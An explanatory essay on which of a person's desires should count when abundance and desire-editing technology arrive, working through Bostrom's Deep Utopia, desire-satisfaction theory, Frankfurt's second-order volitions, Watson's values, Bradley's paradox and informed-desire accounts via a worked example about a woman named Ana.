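# Which of a person's wants should count when scarcity ends and wants can be changed

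## Why abundance leaves open which wants to satisfy

A post-scarcity society is one in which material goods and services are so abundant that almost nobody has to go without them. Medieval peasants already imagined such abundance in the Land of Cockaigne, a paradise where the walls were sausage and the sky rained cheese, as Cuthbertson retells it in *AI and the meaning of life*. By that standard, anyone with a full fridge and a delivery app already lives in abundance.

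Somebody who could supply almost anything would still have to decide which wants to satisfy, because people's wants conflict. That decision gets harder if technology can also change what people want. Philosophers and economists have worked on this problem for decades, and AI researchers took it up more recently. Writers on abundance mostly ask other questions, such as how to reach it, how to share it, or what people would do all day once they had it. A person's *real preference* is the one that has authority over what anyone should do for that person's sake, and theories differ over which one that is.

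### Plenty, and then malleable minds

People have so far grown richer without running out of wants. Almost a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that in a hundred years people would be four to eight times richer and would hardly need to work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, interviewed in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), guesses that people now work about 25% less. Most of the extra productivity went into consumption, and a lot of that into positional goods, whose value depends on how they compare with what other people have. In his example, two billionaires each want the biggest yacht in the world, and no amount of economic growth can satisfy both.

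Writers use "post-scarcity" for worlds that differ in how much work is left for people. Smith's *Nick Bostrom’s Deep Utopia*, a reader's review of Bostrom's book, lists the book's utopias in order: better government and culture, post-scarcity, post-work, post-instrumental and plastic. On this list, people in a post-scarcity utopia still have to work to put the plentiful resources to use. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* uses the term for a world in which AI can do all economically valuable work at almost no cost.

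The problem changes at the far end of the list. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, calls a condition "post-instrumental" when nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose, which covers much more than jobs. Hammerton's (2024) review of the book, also titled *Deep Utopia*, mentions nanobots that would condition the body during sleep and brain editing that would give someone a new skill without study. In a plastic utopia, where Bostrom says human nature becomes "fully malleable", people could configure their bodies and mental states however they liked.

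Most of his book is about what people would have to live for if a machine could do everything better. On The Creative Process, an interview podcast, he raised a separate question that comes from being able to change ourselves, which is what kind of being you would want to be if you could be any kind at all. His first examples, a bad knee and short sight, are easy. Someone with a bad knee already wants to walk without pain, and the repair satisfies that want. Changing the want itself is harder to judge, because the want is what we would normally use to decide whether a change was an improvement.

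Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* describes a person who lives for a billion years and exhausts all the art that could interest her. Bostrom suggests that she could shift her criteria of interest a little, so that finer distinctions begin to matter to her. She would then be changing her taste to suit the art instead of looking for art that suits her taste. *Editable values* are wants and values that people can deliberately change in this way with technology, in themselves or in others.

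All of this is speculative. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, gives an evolutionary reason to doubt that such abundance would last. The first advanced AI system that can copy itself and bind its descendants to a stable design starts a lineage. If the lineage reproduces faster than its members die, it grows exponentially. Different lineages then compete for resources with each other and with beings that have no interest in reproducing. Even a civilisation that used 99.99% of the energy in a region expanding at 99.99% of the speed of light would have a finite amount of energy.

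He may well be right, but the argument counts against the idea that everyone can have whatever they want, not against the idea that values can be edited. If resources do run short, the choice of which wants to satisfy becomes more pressing. A reliable way to strengthen one desire and remove another would be enough to raise the problem, even if minds were not completely malleable.

### Wanting something, and getting it

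A desire is a state of mind that typically comes with tendencies to act, feel and think in certain ways. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Nora wants tea, so she will typically make herself a cup, and if she can't do so right away she will feel the urge to. A preference is a comparison between options, as when Nora would rather have tea than coffee.

Nora's desire for tea is a *first-order desire*, meaning a desire for something other than a desire. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain desire, such as a smoker's wish that she didn't crave cigarettes.

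The desire-satisfaction theory, which Heathwood sets out in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, is the most direct account of how desires bear on whether a life goes well. In its simplest form, the theory is that getting what you want is good in itself for you and not getting it is bad in itself for you. The stronger the desire, the greater the benefit or harm. A desire is satisfied when the thing you want actually happens, whether or not you know about it or feel any satisfaction.

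The theory's main attraction is that it ties a person's good to something she cares about. It is hard to see how we benefit someone by giving her things she doesn't care about and never will. The theory also suits economists, who need something they can measure. According to Heathwood, the early welfare economist A. C. Pigou thought that welfare consisted of states of consciousness, and used people's desires to measure those states indirectly in money. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated getting what one prefers as welfare itself.

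The simple theory has a well-known problem with remote desires. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger on a train who has what looks like a fatal disease. You strongly want the stranger to recover, but you never meet again and never learn that the stranger was later cured. The simple theory implies that the cure makes your life go better, which Parfit thought implausible. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, answers by counting a desire only when the person believes it has come true. He also counts only desires for things a person wants for their own sake. If I want to switch on my CD player only to hear a band, I benefit from hearing the music, and switching on the player adds no further benefit.

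Heathwood's version comes with an explicit scoring rule. A desire that the person believes has come true adds its strength to the score, a desire that she believes has not come true subtracts its strength, and the welfare in a life is the sum:

score = (total strength of the desires she gets) − (total strength of the desires she doesn't get)

The simple theory can include the same rule without the part about belief. The two versions give different results only when a person is ignorant or mistaken about whether she has what she wants, and someone sitting at a piano usually knows she is sitting at one.

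### Ana's evenings

Ana lacks nothing, and her evenings are free. She spends them playing a game, which she wants to do with a strength of 8. She also wants to compose music, with a strength of 5, and she wishes composing moved her more than it does. Abundance hasn't made her evenings longer, so she can spend each one on the game or on composing, but not both.

If Ana spends an evening playing the game, she satisfies a desire of strength 8 and leaves one of strength 5 unsatisfied, for a score of 3. If she composes instead, she scores −3. Alternating gives her 0 over two evenings, compared with 6 for playing on both. By the satisfaction score, the unedited Ana should keep playing.

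Now suppose a technician can change what she wants. Edit D leaves her with only a desire to play the game, and Edit E leaves her with only a desire to compose. In each case, the desire has strength 10.

| | What she does | Score per evening |
|---|---|---|
| Ana as she is | plays the game | 8 − 5 = 3 |
| Ana as she is | composes | 5 − 8 = −3 |
| After edit D | plays the game | 10 |
| After edit E | composes | 10 |

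Either edit scores higher than anything Ana can do with her current desires, so the score favours editing her but doesn't determine which edit to make.

After edit D, Ana still plays the same game each evening, but her score rises from 3 to 10. Five of the seven extra points come from her no longer wanting to compose, and so no longer missing it. The other two come from wanting the game more. Nothing outside her head has improved. Edit E changes every evening of her life, yet both edits receive the same score.

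The tie may be an accident of the numbers, which are artificial. Burdman (2025) argues that desires can be stronger or weaker along several dimensions, none of which is intrinsically privileged. If so, a single figure such as 8 depends on a choice about what to measure. Behaviour is also an unreliable guide. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, which is being disposed for some reason to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. The hours Ana puts into the game would show only that she wants it in the behavioural sense. The example stipulates that she is attracted to both activities and that 8 and 5 measure how much.

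Philosophers also dispute whether a frustrated desire is bad for a person or just a good she goes without. If we stop subtracting points for frustrated desires, playing scores 8, composing scores 5 and each edit still scores 10. The case for editing is then weaker, but editing still scores higher than not editing, and the edits are still tied.

Better measurement wouldn't help much, because the technician sets the strengths. If edit E scored slightly higher, the technician could strengthen the desire in edit D until the scores matched. This works even for a desire to do something pointless. John Rawls imagined a gifted person whose aim in life is to count blades of grass in parks and on lawns. If the technician gives Ana that as her only desire, at strength 10, and a lawn to count, she scores 10 again. When desires are fixed, the score ranks ways of living by how well they fit the person,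 but if someone can choose the desires too, almost any way of living can get a top score, given a strong enough desire for it.

Another way to judge a life doesn't add up satisfactions at all. As Heathwood explains, a desire theorist can look to what the person wants for her life as a whole and call the best life the one she most wants to lead. The two methods can disagree, since a person may prefer a life that contains less satisfaction. Ana might look at edit D, agree that it would give her more of what she'd then want, and refuse it. This seems to me<br>

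(The unfinished "This seems to me" just above is a slip and is dropped; the section goes on from here.)

This improves on the plain sum because it lets her object. But an edit can change her preferences about her whole life as easily as her desire for the game. After edit D she would presumably endorse a life of gaming, so the method also needs a rule for which version of Ana to ask.

A story in *Deep Utopia*, retold in *Book Review*, takes this further. A rich man leaves his fortune to a foundation for the benefit of his space heater. The heater has no preferences for the trustees to satisfy. They add an AI to it, and it gradually becomes superintelligent. A character then asks whether the trustees should have agreed if the heater, early on, had asked to go back to being a heater. A thing with no desires has a satisfaction score of 0, so giving it desires and then meeting them raises the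 total. Unlike the heater, Ana already has desires, including a second-order desire (one about her own desires) that composing moved her more. The numbers above leave out that desire, and whether second-order desires should count is a separate dispute.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Ana's case is about which of one person's wants count. Heathwood asks "Which desires?" of anyone drawn to the desire theory.

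How to combine the wants of different people is a separate question. Even if neither of the two billionaires has any inner conflict, only one of them can own the biggest yacht. A technician could end their rivalry by editing one of them to prefer rowing boats, much as edit D ends the conflict inside Ana, but someone would still have to decide which billionaire to edit.

A further question is who has the authority to decide either of these things. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that, if things go well, "somebody somewhere" will need to decide what we want from the future. He says this could be people in an AI lab, a government, or a deliberation across all of humanity. Being right about what is good for someone doesn't confer this authority. A friend might be correct that Ana would be better off composing and still have no right to edit her. Ana might have every right to choose edit D even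 if it is a mistake.

The economist John Harsanyi held that in deciding what is good for an individual, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". He called this principle preference autonomy, and Heathwood quotes it as a statement of the desire theory. The principle may settle much less than it appears to. It does rule out judging Ana's life by a standard unrelated to what she wants. But gaming and composing are both among her wants, and the principle gives no basis for choosing between them. It also gives no guidance about the yachts. It doesn't even clearly protect her from the technician, who could carry out edit D over her protests, serve her new desire from then on, and claim to have followed her own preferences throughout.

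Finally, suppose Ana lived alone and had sole say over her own mind. She wouldn't need to weigh anyone else's wants or ask anyone's permission, but she would still have to choose between edit D, edit E and staying as she is.

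## From 1971: desires about desires

Ana's satisfaction score left out her wish that composing moved her more. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave such wishes a special standing in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). He wanted to explain what makes someone a person and what free will is, not which wants other people should satisfy. But on his account some of a person's desires are more truly hers than others, and that would be a reason to put them first.

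### Wanting to want

In Frankfurt's broad sense of "want," someone can want a thing without feeling anything about it, without knowing that he wants it, or while wanting something incompatible much more. So we can't tell whether a person will do something just from knowing that he wants to. Frankfurt therefore reserves the word "will" for an effective desire, one that moves a person all the way to action. A person's will can differ from what he intends. He may firmly intend to go running, then act on a stronger desire to stay in bed.

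A person can want to have a desire without wanting it to be his will, the desire that moves him to act. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats people addicted to narcotics. The physician thinks he would help his patients more if he understood their craving, so he wants to feel a real craving himself, one that inclines him to some extent to take the drug. But he doesn't want to take it, and he may even arrange things so that he can't. Giving him the drug today might not satisfy any desire he has.

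By contrast, a man who wants to concentrate on his work may also want that desire to be the one he acts on, rather than being curious about what it feels like. Frankfurt calls this a *second-order volition*, a desire to be moved to act by a particular desire. Frankfurt thinks that, unlike the physician's wish, it requires the person to have the first-order desire already, because nobody can coherently want to be moved by a desire he lacks.

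The difference would matter a great deal to anyone who offered to edit desires. A technician who gave the physician the craving and then a daily supply of the drug would have badly misunderstood the request, because the physician wanted only to feel the craving.

### Three addicts

Frankfurt next describes people with the same physiological addiction, all of whom take the drug every time the craving comes.

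The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it without success. He wants to take the drug, but he also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt says that by forming this second-order volition, the addict identifies himself with the desire to abstain and withdraws from the craving. *Identification* is the relation to a desire that makes it one's own rather than a force acting on one. Frankfurt uses this idea to explain how addicts can say they take the drug against their will even though the craving is in their own minds.

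A *wanton* has no second-order volitions. A wanton addict may have conflicting desires about the drug, but he doesn't care which of them he acts on. Even if he plans cleverly to get his next dose, it never occurs to him to ask whether he wants this craving to move him. Frankfurt counts very young children and all non-human animals with desires as wantons, and perhaps some adults. He denies that wantons are persons, though he admits that it is somewhat arbitrary to withhold the word "person" from a creature that has second-order desires but no second-order volitions.

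The willing addict is delighted with his condition. If the craving began to fade, he would try to renew it. Frankfurt says that the addict's will isn't free, since he would take the drug whatever he thought about it. Yet he takes it freely, because he has the will he wants, and he may be morally responsible for taking it. Sripada (2017) points out in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* that the willing and unwilling addicts both lack control over what they do but differ in whether their actions express their selves.

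Someone who wants to help could easily take this as advice to help the unwilling addict abstain, even if his craving is far stronger than his desire to abstain, and to leave the willing addict alone or perhaps bring him the drug. With the wanton, the helper would have only the strength of his desires to go on.

Frankfurt doesn't give this advice. He says a second-order volition needn't be a moral judgement, and that a person may form one capriciously, without serious thought. It is unclear, then, why it should decide which desires are really the person's own.

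### One more desire

Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) pressed that question by asking whether someone could be a wanton about his second-order desires. Suppose an addict wants the drug, wants to abstain, and wants to act on the desire to abstain, but doesn't care whether that last desire is satisfied. Watson argues that a second-order volition is itself only a desire, so adding it to a conflict increases "the number of contenders" without giving any of them a special place.

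If the addict's second-order volition counts because a third-order desire supports it, then the third-order desire also needs something to give it authority, and so on without end.

Looking to second-order desires may not produce a clear preference. *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will*, a 1988 paper by Eleonore Stump, gives an example based on a Dostoyevsky character. Verkhovensky wants to have a desire to gamble because his friends would like him for it, but he also wants to be rid of that desire because Mrs Stavrogin would admire him for that. Whether he gambles or not, he acts against one of his second-order desires.

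Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He wrote that nothing stops a person from climbing to ever higher orders of desire except common sense and, perhaps, "a saving fatigue". But he thought people could stop without being arbitrary. When someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. If you ask the man who wholly wants to be moved by his desire to work whether he wants to want that, he can answer that he has already settled the matter.

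Watson calls this reply either lame or an admission of defeat. If a decisive commitment is just a refusal to consider any higher desires, then it is arbitrary. If it is something more, then the explanation rests on the commitment rather than on the levels of desire. A person could just as well commit directly to staying off the drug, without forming any desire about his desires. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, also finds a "makeshift or stopgap air" in Frankfurt's answer. He complains that if a commitment's standing comes from blocking the regress, Frankfurt never explains what entitles it to overrule other desires.

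The regress is probably the less serious half of this objection. Real people don't form desires beyond the second or third level, and a theory of real people could accept that limit. The missing authority is already a problem at the second level, even if nobody asks about the third.

### Valuing as distinct from desiring

In Watson's own proposal, the authority comes from a person's judgements about what is good. He borrows Plato's idea that such judgements are a source of motivation separate from appetites and passions. A squash player who is losing humiliatingly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player wants to do this even though he sees no value in it at all, not even a slight value that other considerations outweigh.

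Watson contrasts two people who abstain from sex. Both desire it, but only one of them values it. He thinks sex is worth something but that celibacy would fulfil him more, so he regards himself as giving something up. The other believes his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and doesn't think he loses anything by abstaining.

On this account, a person's values are the principles and ends she would describe, when calm and not deceiving herself, as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Her values and factual beliefs together produce her judgements about what to do, all things considered. Her motivational system is whatever moves her to act. She is free to the extent that she does what she judges best, so the unwilling addict is unfree because he acts against his own judgement.

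Watson can still explain why the unwilling addict has a second-order volition. The addict judges that he should abstain, and his reasons for abstaining are also reasons to want the desire to abstain to move him. Frankfurt had started from the desire about desires. For Watson it is a by-product of a judgement about what to do. (David Lewis later brought the two ideas back together by defining valuing as wanting to want.)

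Watson's answer to the regress is better than a refusal to go on. He argues that a person can reject any one of her values only by relying on others that she still accepts. She can't step back from all of them at once and still have a point of view to judge from. She therefore has no higher standard for judging her values as a whole, and the regress ends without anyone having to cut it off.

It is less clear that Watson has found the person's real self. In "Free Action and Free Will" (1987), he conceded that someone can throw herself into an activity she doesn't think best, without being compelled or wishing she were doing something else. Values are also hard to identify. A strong desire can colour someone's judgement while it lasts. A person's upbringing can make her averse to divorce, and make her feel guilty if she goes through with one, although she sees no justification for staying married.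 Watson says she doesn't value staying married, but she might well talk as though she did.

Stump tries to keep Frankfurt's levels of desire and add judgement to them. In her version, a person has a second-order volition only if their intellect represents the first-order volition as the good to pursue. Stump allows the reasoning behind this to be hasty, invalid or even unconscious. That fits how people make up their minds, but it makes it harder to see why the resulting volition should have much authority.

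### Wholeheartedness and satisfaction

Frankfurt returned to the problem in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), where he compared making a commitment with checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures can check the answer, then check the check, and so on forever. He stops when he is confident that more checking would give the same result, and stopping there isn't arbitrary. Frankfurt now said that a commitment is decisive when a person makes it believing that no further accurate inquiry would change his mind. *Wholeheartedness* means not being divided about which of one's desires to side with.

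This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness. But checking a column of figures makes sense because it has a correct total, and it is unclear what the addict would be checking. If he is checking whether abstaining is really worth it, Frankfurt now holds something close to Watson's view. If he is only checking whether his other desires agree, his confidence is a prediction about more desires, which have no more authority than the ones he started with.

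In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt dropped the need for a further act of endorsement. A person identifies with a desire when he has a higher-order desire in its favour and is *satisfied* with that higher-order desire. Being satisfied means having no interest in changing the state of one's own mind. Since satisfaction is only the absence of such an interest, it doesn't need to be endorsed.

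That does stop the regress, but people can lack any interest in changing for bad reasons, such as depression or exhaustion. Frankfurt partly anticipated this by requiring that the absence of restlessness come from the person's understanding of his own condition, without his having contrived it. This rules out an exhausted man who has stopped thinking about his life, but it might not rule out a man who thinks about it constantly with a mind that somebody else has adjusted.

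### When the higher desire is the worse guide

Even if one of these answers works, it only shows how a higher desire can settle which of a person's desires are his own, and the higher desire might settle this wrongly. Pomona College's lecture notes on Frankfurt's essay ask students to think of someone who would be freer acting on his first-order desires than on his second-order ones.

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly has a well-known candidate in Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes he is stealing from Jim's owner, and he resolves to turn Jim in. When he gets the chance he can't do it, and he concludes that he is weak and bad. Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that spending time with Jim has led Huck to see him as a fellow human being. In her view, Huck acts for that reason, though he couldn't state it, and deserves praise for it.

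Huck would prefer to be moved by his desire to do what he was taught. If his second-order volition tells us who he really is, then the real Huck hands Jim back to slavery, and his decency is a force acting on him from outside. Watson's theory has the same problem. If we asked Huck in a cool moment what a defensible life involves, he would probably say respecting other people's property. Watson might classify this as mere upbringing, like the aversion to divorce. But unlike the woman in that example, Huck sees a justification for his attitude, because the people who raised him gave him one.

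A blog post about wanting to want raises the same problem with two cases. Mimi is addicted to heroin and wants not to want it. Larry is a closeted gay man whose upbringing taught him that homosexuality is wrong. He is attracted to his friend Ted, finds the attraction repulsive and desperately wants to be rid of it. Mimi and Larry each have a desire they want to lose. Yet most people will side with Mimi's wish to be free of heroin, and will agree with the blogger that Larry's wish to lose the attraction, rather than the attraction itself, is alien to him.

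So we must be telling Mimi and Larry apart by something other than the order of their desires. One suggestion from the post's readers is that Larry mainly wants to do the right thing but has a false belief about what that is, whereas Mimi is right that heroin gets in the way of things she cares about. She would mind heroin much less if it were harmless. That may be correct, but on this view what counts is what Larry would want if he knew better, not what he wants to want.

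Larry is also uncomfortably similar to Watson's man who blames his sexual inclinations on the devil. By Watson's definition, that man values getting rid of the inclinations, so a helper who deferred to his values would offer to remove his sexuality.

### Which desires make a life go better

Even if second-order volitions reliably picked out the desires that are a person's own, it wouldn't follow that only those desires matter to how well her life goes. Heathwood would count first-order and second-order desires alike, though he says that arguing fully against each restriction other philosophers have proposed is beyond the scope of his paper.

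A case from Derek Parfit helps explain why it is tempting to restrict which desires count. Somebody injects you with an addictive drug and gives you a lifetime's supply. Every morning you wake with a very strong desire for another dose, which you satisfy at once. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful. Your total of satisfied desires rises every day, but it is hard to believe that you are any better off.

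One way to avoid this result is to count only desires that a person wants to have, since few people would want that one. Heathwood thinks he can avoid it by counting only desires that involve genuine attraction. An advantage of his approach is that it doesn't exclude ordinary, unexamined pleasures. On Frankfurt's account, babies and dogs have no second-order volitions, but their lives can surely go well or badly.

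Another of Heathwood's cases counts against the restriction more directly, though he uses it to make a point about timing. A smoker resolves to quit. For a month he craves cigarettes almost constantly but manages not to smoke. Each day he gets what he most wants, which is also what he wants to want. If the cravings don't count, he has had an excellent month, yet he would say he never wants to repeat it. Heathwood adds a version in which the man dies at the end of the month from an unrelated brain aneurysm, so he never gets the benefits of quitting. It then looks as if he would have been better off smoking.

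Suppose you crave the last slice of pizza but tell your friend you're full so that she will have it. You would make the same choice again, and you identify wholeheartedly with your generosity, but you have still given something up. The desire a person most identifies with can be a desire to be worse off for somebody else's sake, so it may have authority over what she should do without being a measure of what is good for her.

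The opposite restriction, counting only first-order desires, is no better. Bradley (2006), in *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, imagines a woman who reads a lot of Epicurus, gets rid of most of her desires, then regrets it and wants some of them back. If she succeeds, a desire theorist should say that her life has improved. This leaves a theory that counts desires at every level, which is more or less what Heathwood wants. Such a theory also counts a person's desires about his own level of welfare.

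### Wanting one's life to go badly

Bradley shows how the arithmetic can then go wrong. Epimenides has only two desires. He wants an apple, with strength 5, and doesn't get one. He also wants his life to go badly, with strength 10. Is this second desire satisfied?

Suppose he gets his wish. Then his score is 10 − 5 = 5. A positive score means his life is going well, so he doesn't get his wish after all.

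If he doesn't get his wish, his score is −5 − 10 = −15. His life is then going badly, which is what he wanted, so he does get his wish.

So his desire for his life to go badly is satisfied if and only if it isn't. The example has only two desires to keep the arithmetic short, and the same problem arises in a fuller life whenever everything else in it nearly balances. Some people do sometimes seem to want their lives to go badly.

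If the desire theory is true, a wish for a bad life is a wish that one's desires go unsatisfied, so it looks like a second-order desire. We could exclude it by counting only first-order desires, but that would also exclude the desire of the reader of Epicurus. We could instead count only rational or worthy desires. Bradley responds with the example of Jeff, who has done terrible things and, in his better moments, wants to suffer for them. This desire seems neither irrational nor unworthy. If we say that Jeff wants a bad life only for the sake of justice, his desire for justice leads to the same contradiction.

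Banning desires about one's whole life doesn't help either. Suppose someone lives for two days and has one desire on each. On Tuesday he wants Wednesday not to go well. On Wednesday he wants Tuesday to have gone well. If Tuesday goes well, he must have got his Tuesday wish, so Wednesday doesn't go well. But then he didn't get his Wednesday wish, so Tuesday didn't go well. Assuming that Tuesday doesn't go well leads to a contradiction in the same way.

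The puzzle resembles the liar paradox, which concerns the sentence "This sentence is false". Bradley isn't satisfied with leaving it to the logicians, because the liar sentence is obviously defective, while there is nothing odd about the thought that one's life is going badly. The contradiction appears only when we add the desire theory or one of its relatives.

Heathwood, in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, replies that the paradox can arise without any theory of welfare. Imagine a man who wants, with strength 10, to have more frustration than satisfaction overall, and who has 6 units of frustration from elsewhere. His balance is −6, so his desire is satisfied. But that satisfaction adds 10, which raises the balance to 4, so his desire is not satisfied. If desires alone can produce this paradox, then everyone who believes in desires needs a solution, and the desire theorist can borrow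 it. This seems a fair defence of the desire theory, but Bradley objects that it doesn't rescue every theory with the same problem, such as a version of hedonism on which pleasure is worth more when the thing that pleases you is true.

Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, considers denying that anyone could have Epimenides' desires. On one account, to desire something is to sort possible worlds into those you want and those you don't, and no consistent sorting fits Epimenides' desires. Someone might pay a hypnotist to implant the desire and sincerely believe that it had worked, but still not have the desire. But the same reasoning would rule out a pair of people, A and B, where A's only desire is that B be well off and B's only desire is that A be badly off. Skow finds it hard to call such a pair impossible.

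He prefers to let satisfaction come in degrees. Someone who wants to run a marathon in three hours and finishes in 3:01 has nearly got what he wanted. Let *W* be Epimenides' welfare, and suppose that it can't go below −15 or above 15. Let *d* be the degree to which he gets his wish for a bad life. It runs from 1, when his life is as bad as possible, to −1, when it is as good as possible, so in the simplest case

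*d* = −*W*/15

His welfare is the sum of what he loses by not getting the apple and what he gains from the wish:

*W* = −5 + 10*d*

These equations have one solution, *d* = 0.2 and *W* = −3. Epimenides has a mildly bad life and gets his wish to a small degree, which restores 2 of the 5 points he lost over the apple. The exact limits and the straight line don't matter, because some value of *W* will satisfy both equations as long as *d* changes smoothly with *W*.

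Skow admits that his solution rules out one kind of desire: a desire for a bad life that is completely satisfied if the life's score is negative and not satisfied at all otherwise. He doubts that people can tell by introspection whether they have such a desire. This is a fairly small drawback for a solution that keeps desires of every order in the sum.

### Ana's second-order wish

Ana's wish about composing could be like the physician's, if she would be content to feel a stronger pull towards the piano and keep playing her game. But if she wants to act on her desire to compose, she has a second-order volition, and when she plays the game she resembles the unwilling addict, though her compulsion is presumably milder.

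If her second-order wish is just one more desire, what she should do depends on its strength. At strength 4, an evening of gaming scores 8 − 5 − 4 = −1 and an evening of composing scores 5 − 8 + 4 = 1, so she should compose. At strength 2, gaming again scores higher, 1 to −1. On Frankfurt's account, she identifies with composing at either strength.

Frankfurt's theory also supports the technician's edits much less than the satisfaction score did. Edits D and E each left Ana with a single first-order desire and no second-order volition, so both made her a wanton.

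A gentler technician could make a different edit, E2, which raises her desire to compose from 5 to 10 and leaves the rest of her mind alone. She would still miss the game a little, but she would have the will she wanted, and if she had asked for the edit she could take some credit for it, as an addict can for going into rehab. This breaks the tie that the score left between gaming and composing.

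Edit F changes both levels together. It removes her desire to compose, raises her desire for the game to 10, and makes her want to be someone who acts on that desire.

| | Desire she acts on | Desire she wants to act on | In Frankfurt's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana as she is | the game | composing | acts against the will she wants |
| After edit D | the game | none | a wanton |
| After edit E | composing | none | a wanton |
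| After edit E2 | composing | composing | has the will she wants |
| After edit F | the game | the game | has the will she wants |

After edit F, Ana's position is at least as good as the willing addict's. She has no reservations and no interest in changing. Frankfurt could point out that she didn't align her desires herself, and he did think that freedom of the will involves more than a lucky match between them. But he also wrote that a person could have free will even if someone else were responsible for it. Critics reply that a person whose higher desires come from someone else is a puppet. They are objecting to where her desires came from, so pointing to how they are arranged doesn't answer the objection.

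Watson's theory protects her a little more. If edit F doesn't change her judgement, she may still say in a cool moment that composing is the better way to spend her life. In that case she doesn't value gaming, even though she now wants it and wants to want it. But if the technician changed that judgement as well, and she could fluently defend a life of gaming, Watson would have no more grounds than Frankfurt for saying that she had the wrong values.

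Under either theory, Ana can refuse edit F beforehand because she wants to be moved by composing and thinks composing is worth doing. After the edit, she would refuse an offer to change her back, for the same kinds of reasons.

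## From 1979: what one would want with full information

Larry's wish to lose his attraction to Ted suggested that a helper should ask what he would want if he were better informed. Philosophers who take this approach count a person's *idealised preferences*, meaning what she would want under better conditions, such as full information, or what she would then want for her actual self.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two everyday reasons for looking past actual desires. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage is doomed, so getting what she wants wouldn't benefit her. Someone else may have no desire for pineapple but would benefit from having it, because he would love it if he tried it.

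If only actual desires counted, it would also be hard to see how anyone could be wrong about what to want. The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) raises this objection to the view that something is wrong for you whenever you disapprove of it. On that view, reflection would be pointless because you would already be as morally discerning as you could be.

The idea of correcting desires with information is over a century old. Henry Sidgwick identified the good with what a person would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. Later philosophers disagreed about what this forecast has to include, and about whether the person who has it should choose for herself or give advice.

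### From Brandt to Lewis

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a test called cognitive psychotherapy. The person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, at moments when they could affect the desire. The desire is rational if it survives this process and irrational if it fades. The process may use only facts, not praise, blame, rewards or appeals to the person's values. If a single bite left someone averse to all dogs, that aversion would probably fail the test, and Larry's disgust might too.

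Allan Gibbard objected that vivid facts can also do damage. Someone who dwelt on what other people's insides are like might lose all desire to eat in company, but that wouldn't show he had been irrational to enjoy dinner with friends.

The test has a different weakness when a technician can edit desires. Brandt accepted that some desires might be too deeply rooted for any amount of information to remove, and by his definition those desires are rational. A technician could therefore give Ana a desire for her game that no fact would weaken, and that desire would pass the test.

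John Harsanyi had drawn a related distinction in the 1977 paper that contains his principle of preference autonomy. A person's *manifest* preferences are the ones her behaviour reveals, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless thinking or strong emotion. Her *true* preferences are the ones she would have if she had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. This let Harsanyi say, without judging people by anyone else's standard, that they sometimes want what is bad for them.

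Harsanyi asks for more than Brandt does, because he also requires calm and careful thought, which facts alone don't guarantee. He also wants to exclude sadism, envy and malice when adding up a society's welfare. He can't justify this by saying that such wants come from a lack of information, because a malicious person may understand perfectly well what she is doing.

In "Facts and Values" (1986), Peter Railton turned the informed self into an adviser. On this view, something is good for me if my fully informed self, considering my situation, would want me to want it (Shemmer 2011, *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*).

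The change matters because the informed self doesn't have the actual self's problems. A fully informed Ana would already know everything about harmony, so she wouldn't want composition lessons for herself, but she might well want the actual Ana to take some. If we asked only what the informed Ana would want for herself, we would wrongly conclude that lessons wouldn't benefit the actual Ana, who needs them because she lacks that knowledge.

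The philosopher Michael Smith later used a version of Watson's squash player example to make a similar point. A perfectly rational player would walk over and shake the winner's hand. If the actual player went over, he would be so angry that he would hit the winner. So he shouldn't copy his rational self, who would advise him to leave the court.

Shemmer argues that the adviser can't reasonably want Ana to want something unless Ana could rationally acquire that desire, which depends on what information the adviser could reliably convey to her. The adviser may be unable to pass on her best advice if she has learned things that Ana could never understand.

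In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), David Lewis defined valuing something as wanting to want it, and added an idealisation. He held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance. Sobel points out that this requires completely accurate imagination but not knowledge of every fact. The idealisation helps with the case of Huckleberry Finn, who wants to be moved by his desire to turn Jim in, but might not want that if he could fully imagine what slavery would be like for Jim.

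### One adviser, several lives

Railton's adviser has to know what each of Ana's possible lives would be like, and the adviser may be able to learn some of this only by living them. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this makes the approach unworkable. The pseudonymous writer Gwern reconstructs the argument in *Against utilitarianism* and distinguishes a serial version of the adviser from an amnesiac one.

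The serial adviser lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, but her memories of earlier lives change the later ones. In Sobel's example, someone who has already kissed several people can't find out what a different first kiss would have been like for her.

The amnesiac adviser forgets each life before she starts the next, so she experiences each first kiss as a first. But her judgements of the lives may then depend on which one she is living. If she recovers all her memories at the end, she still needs a way to combine those judgements, and she has no more information to learn.

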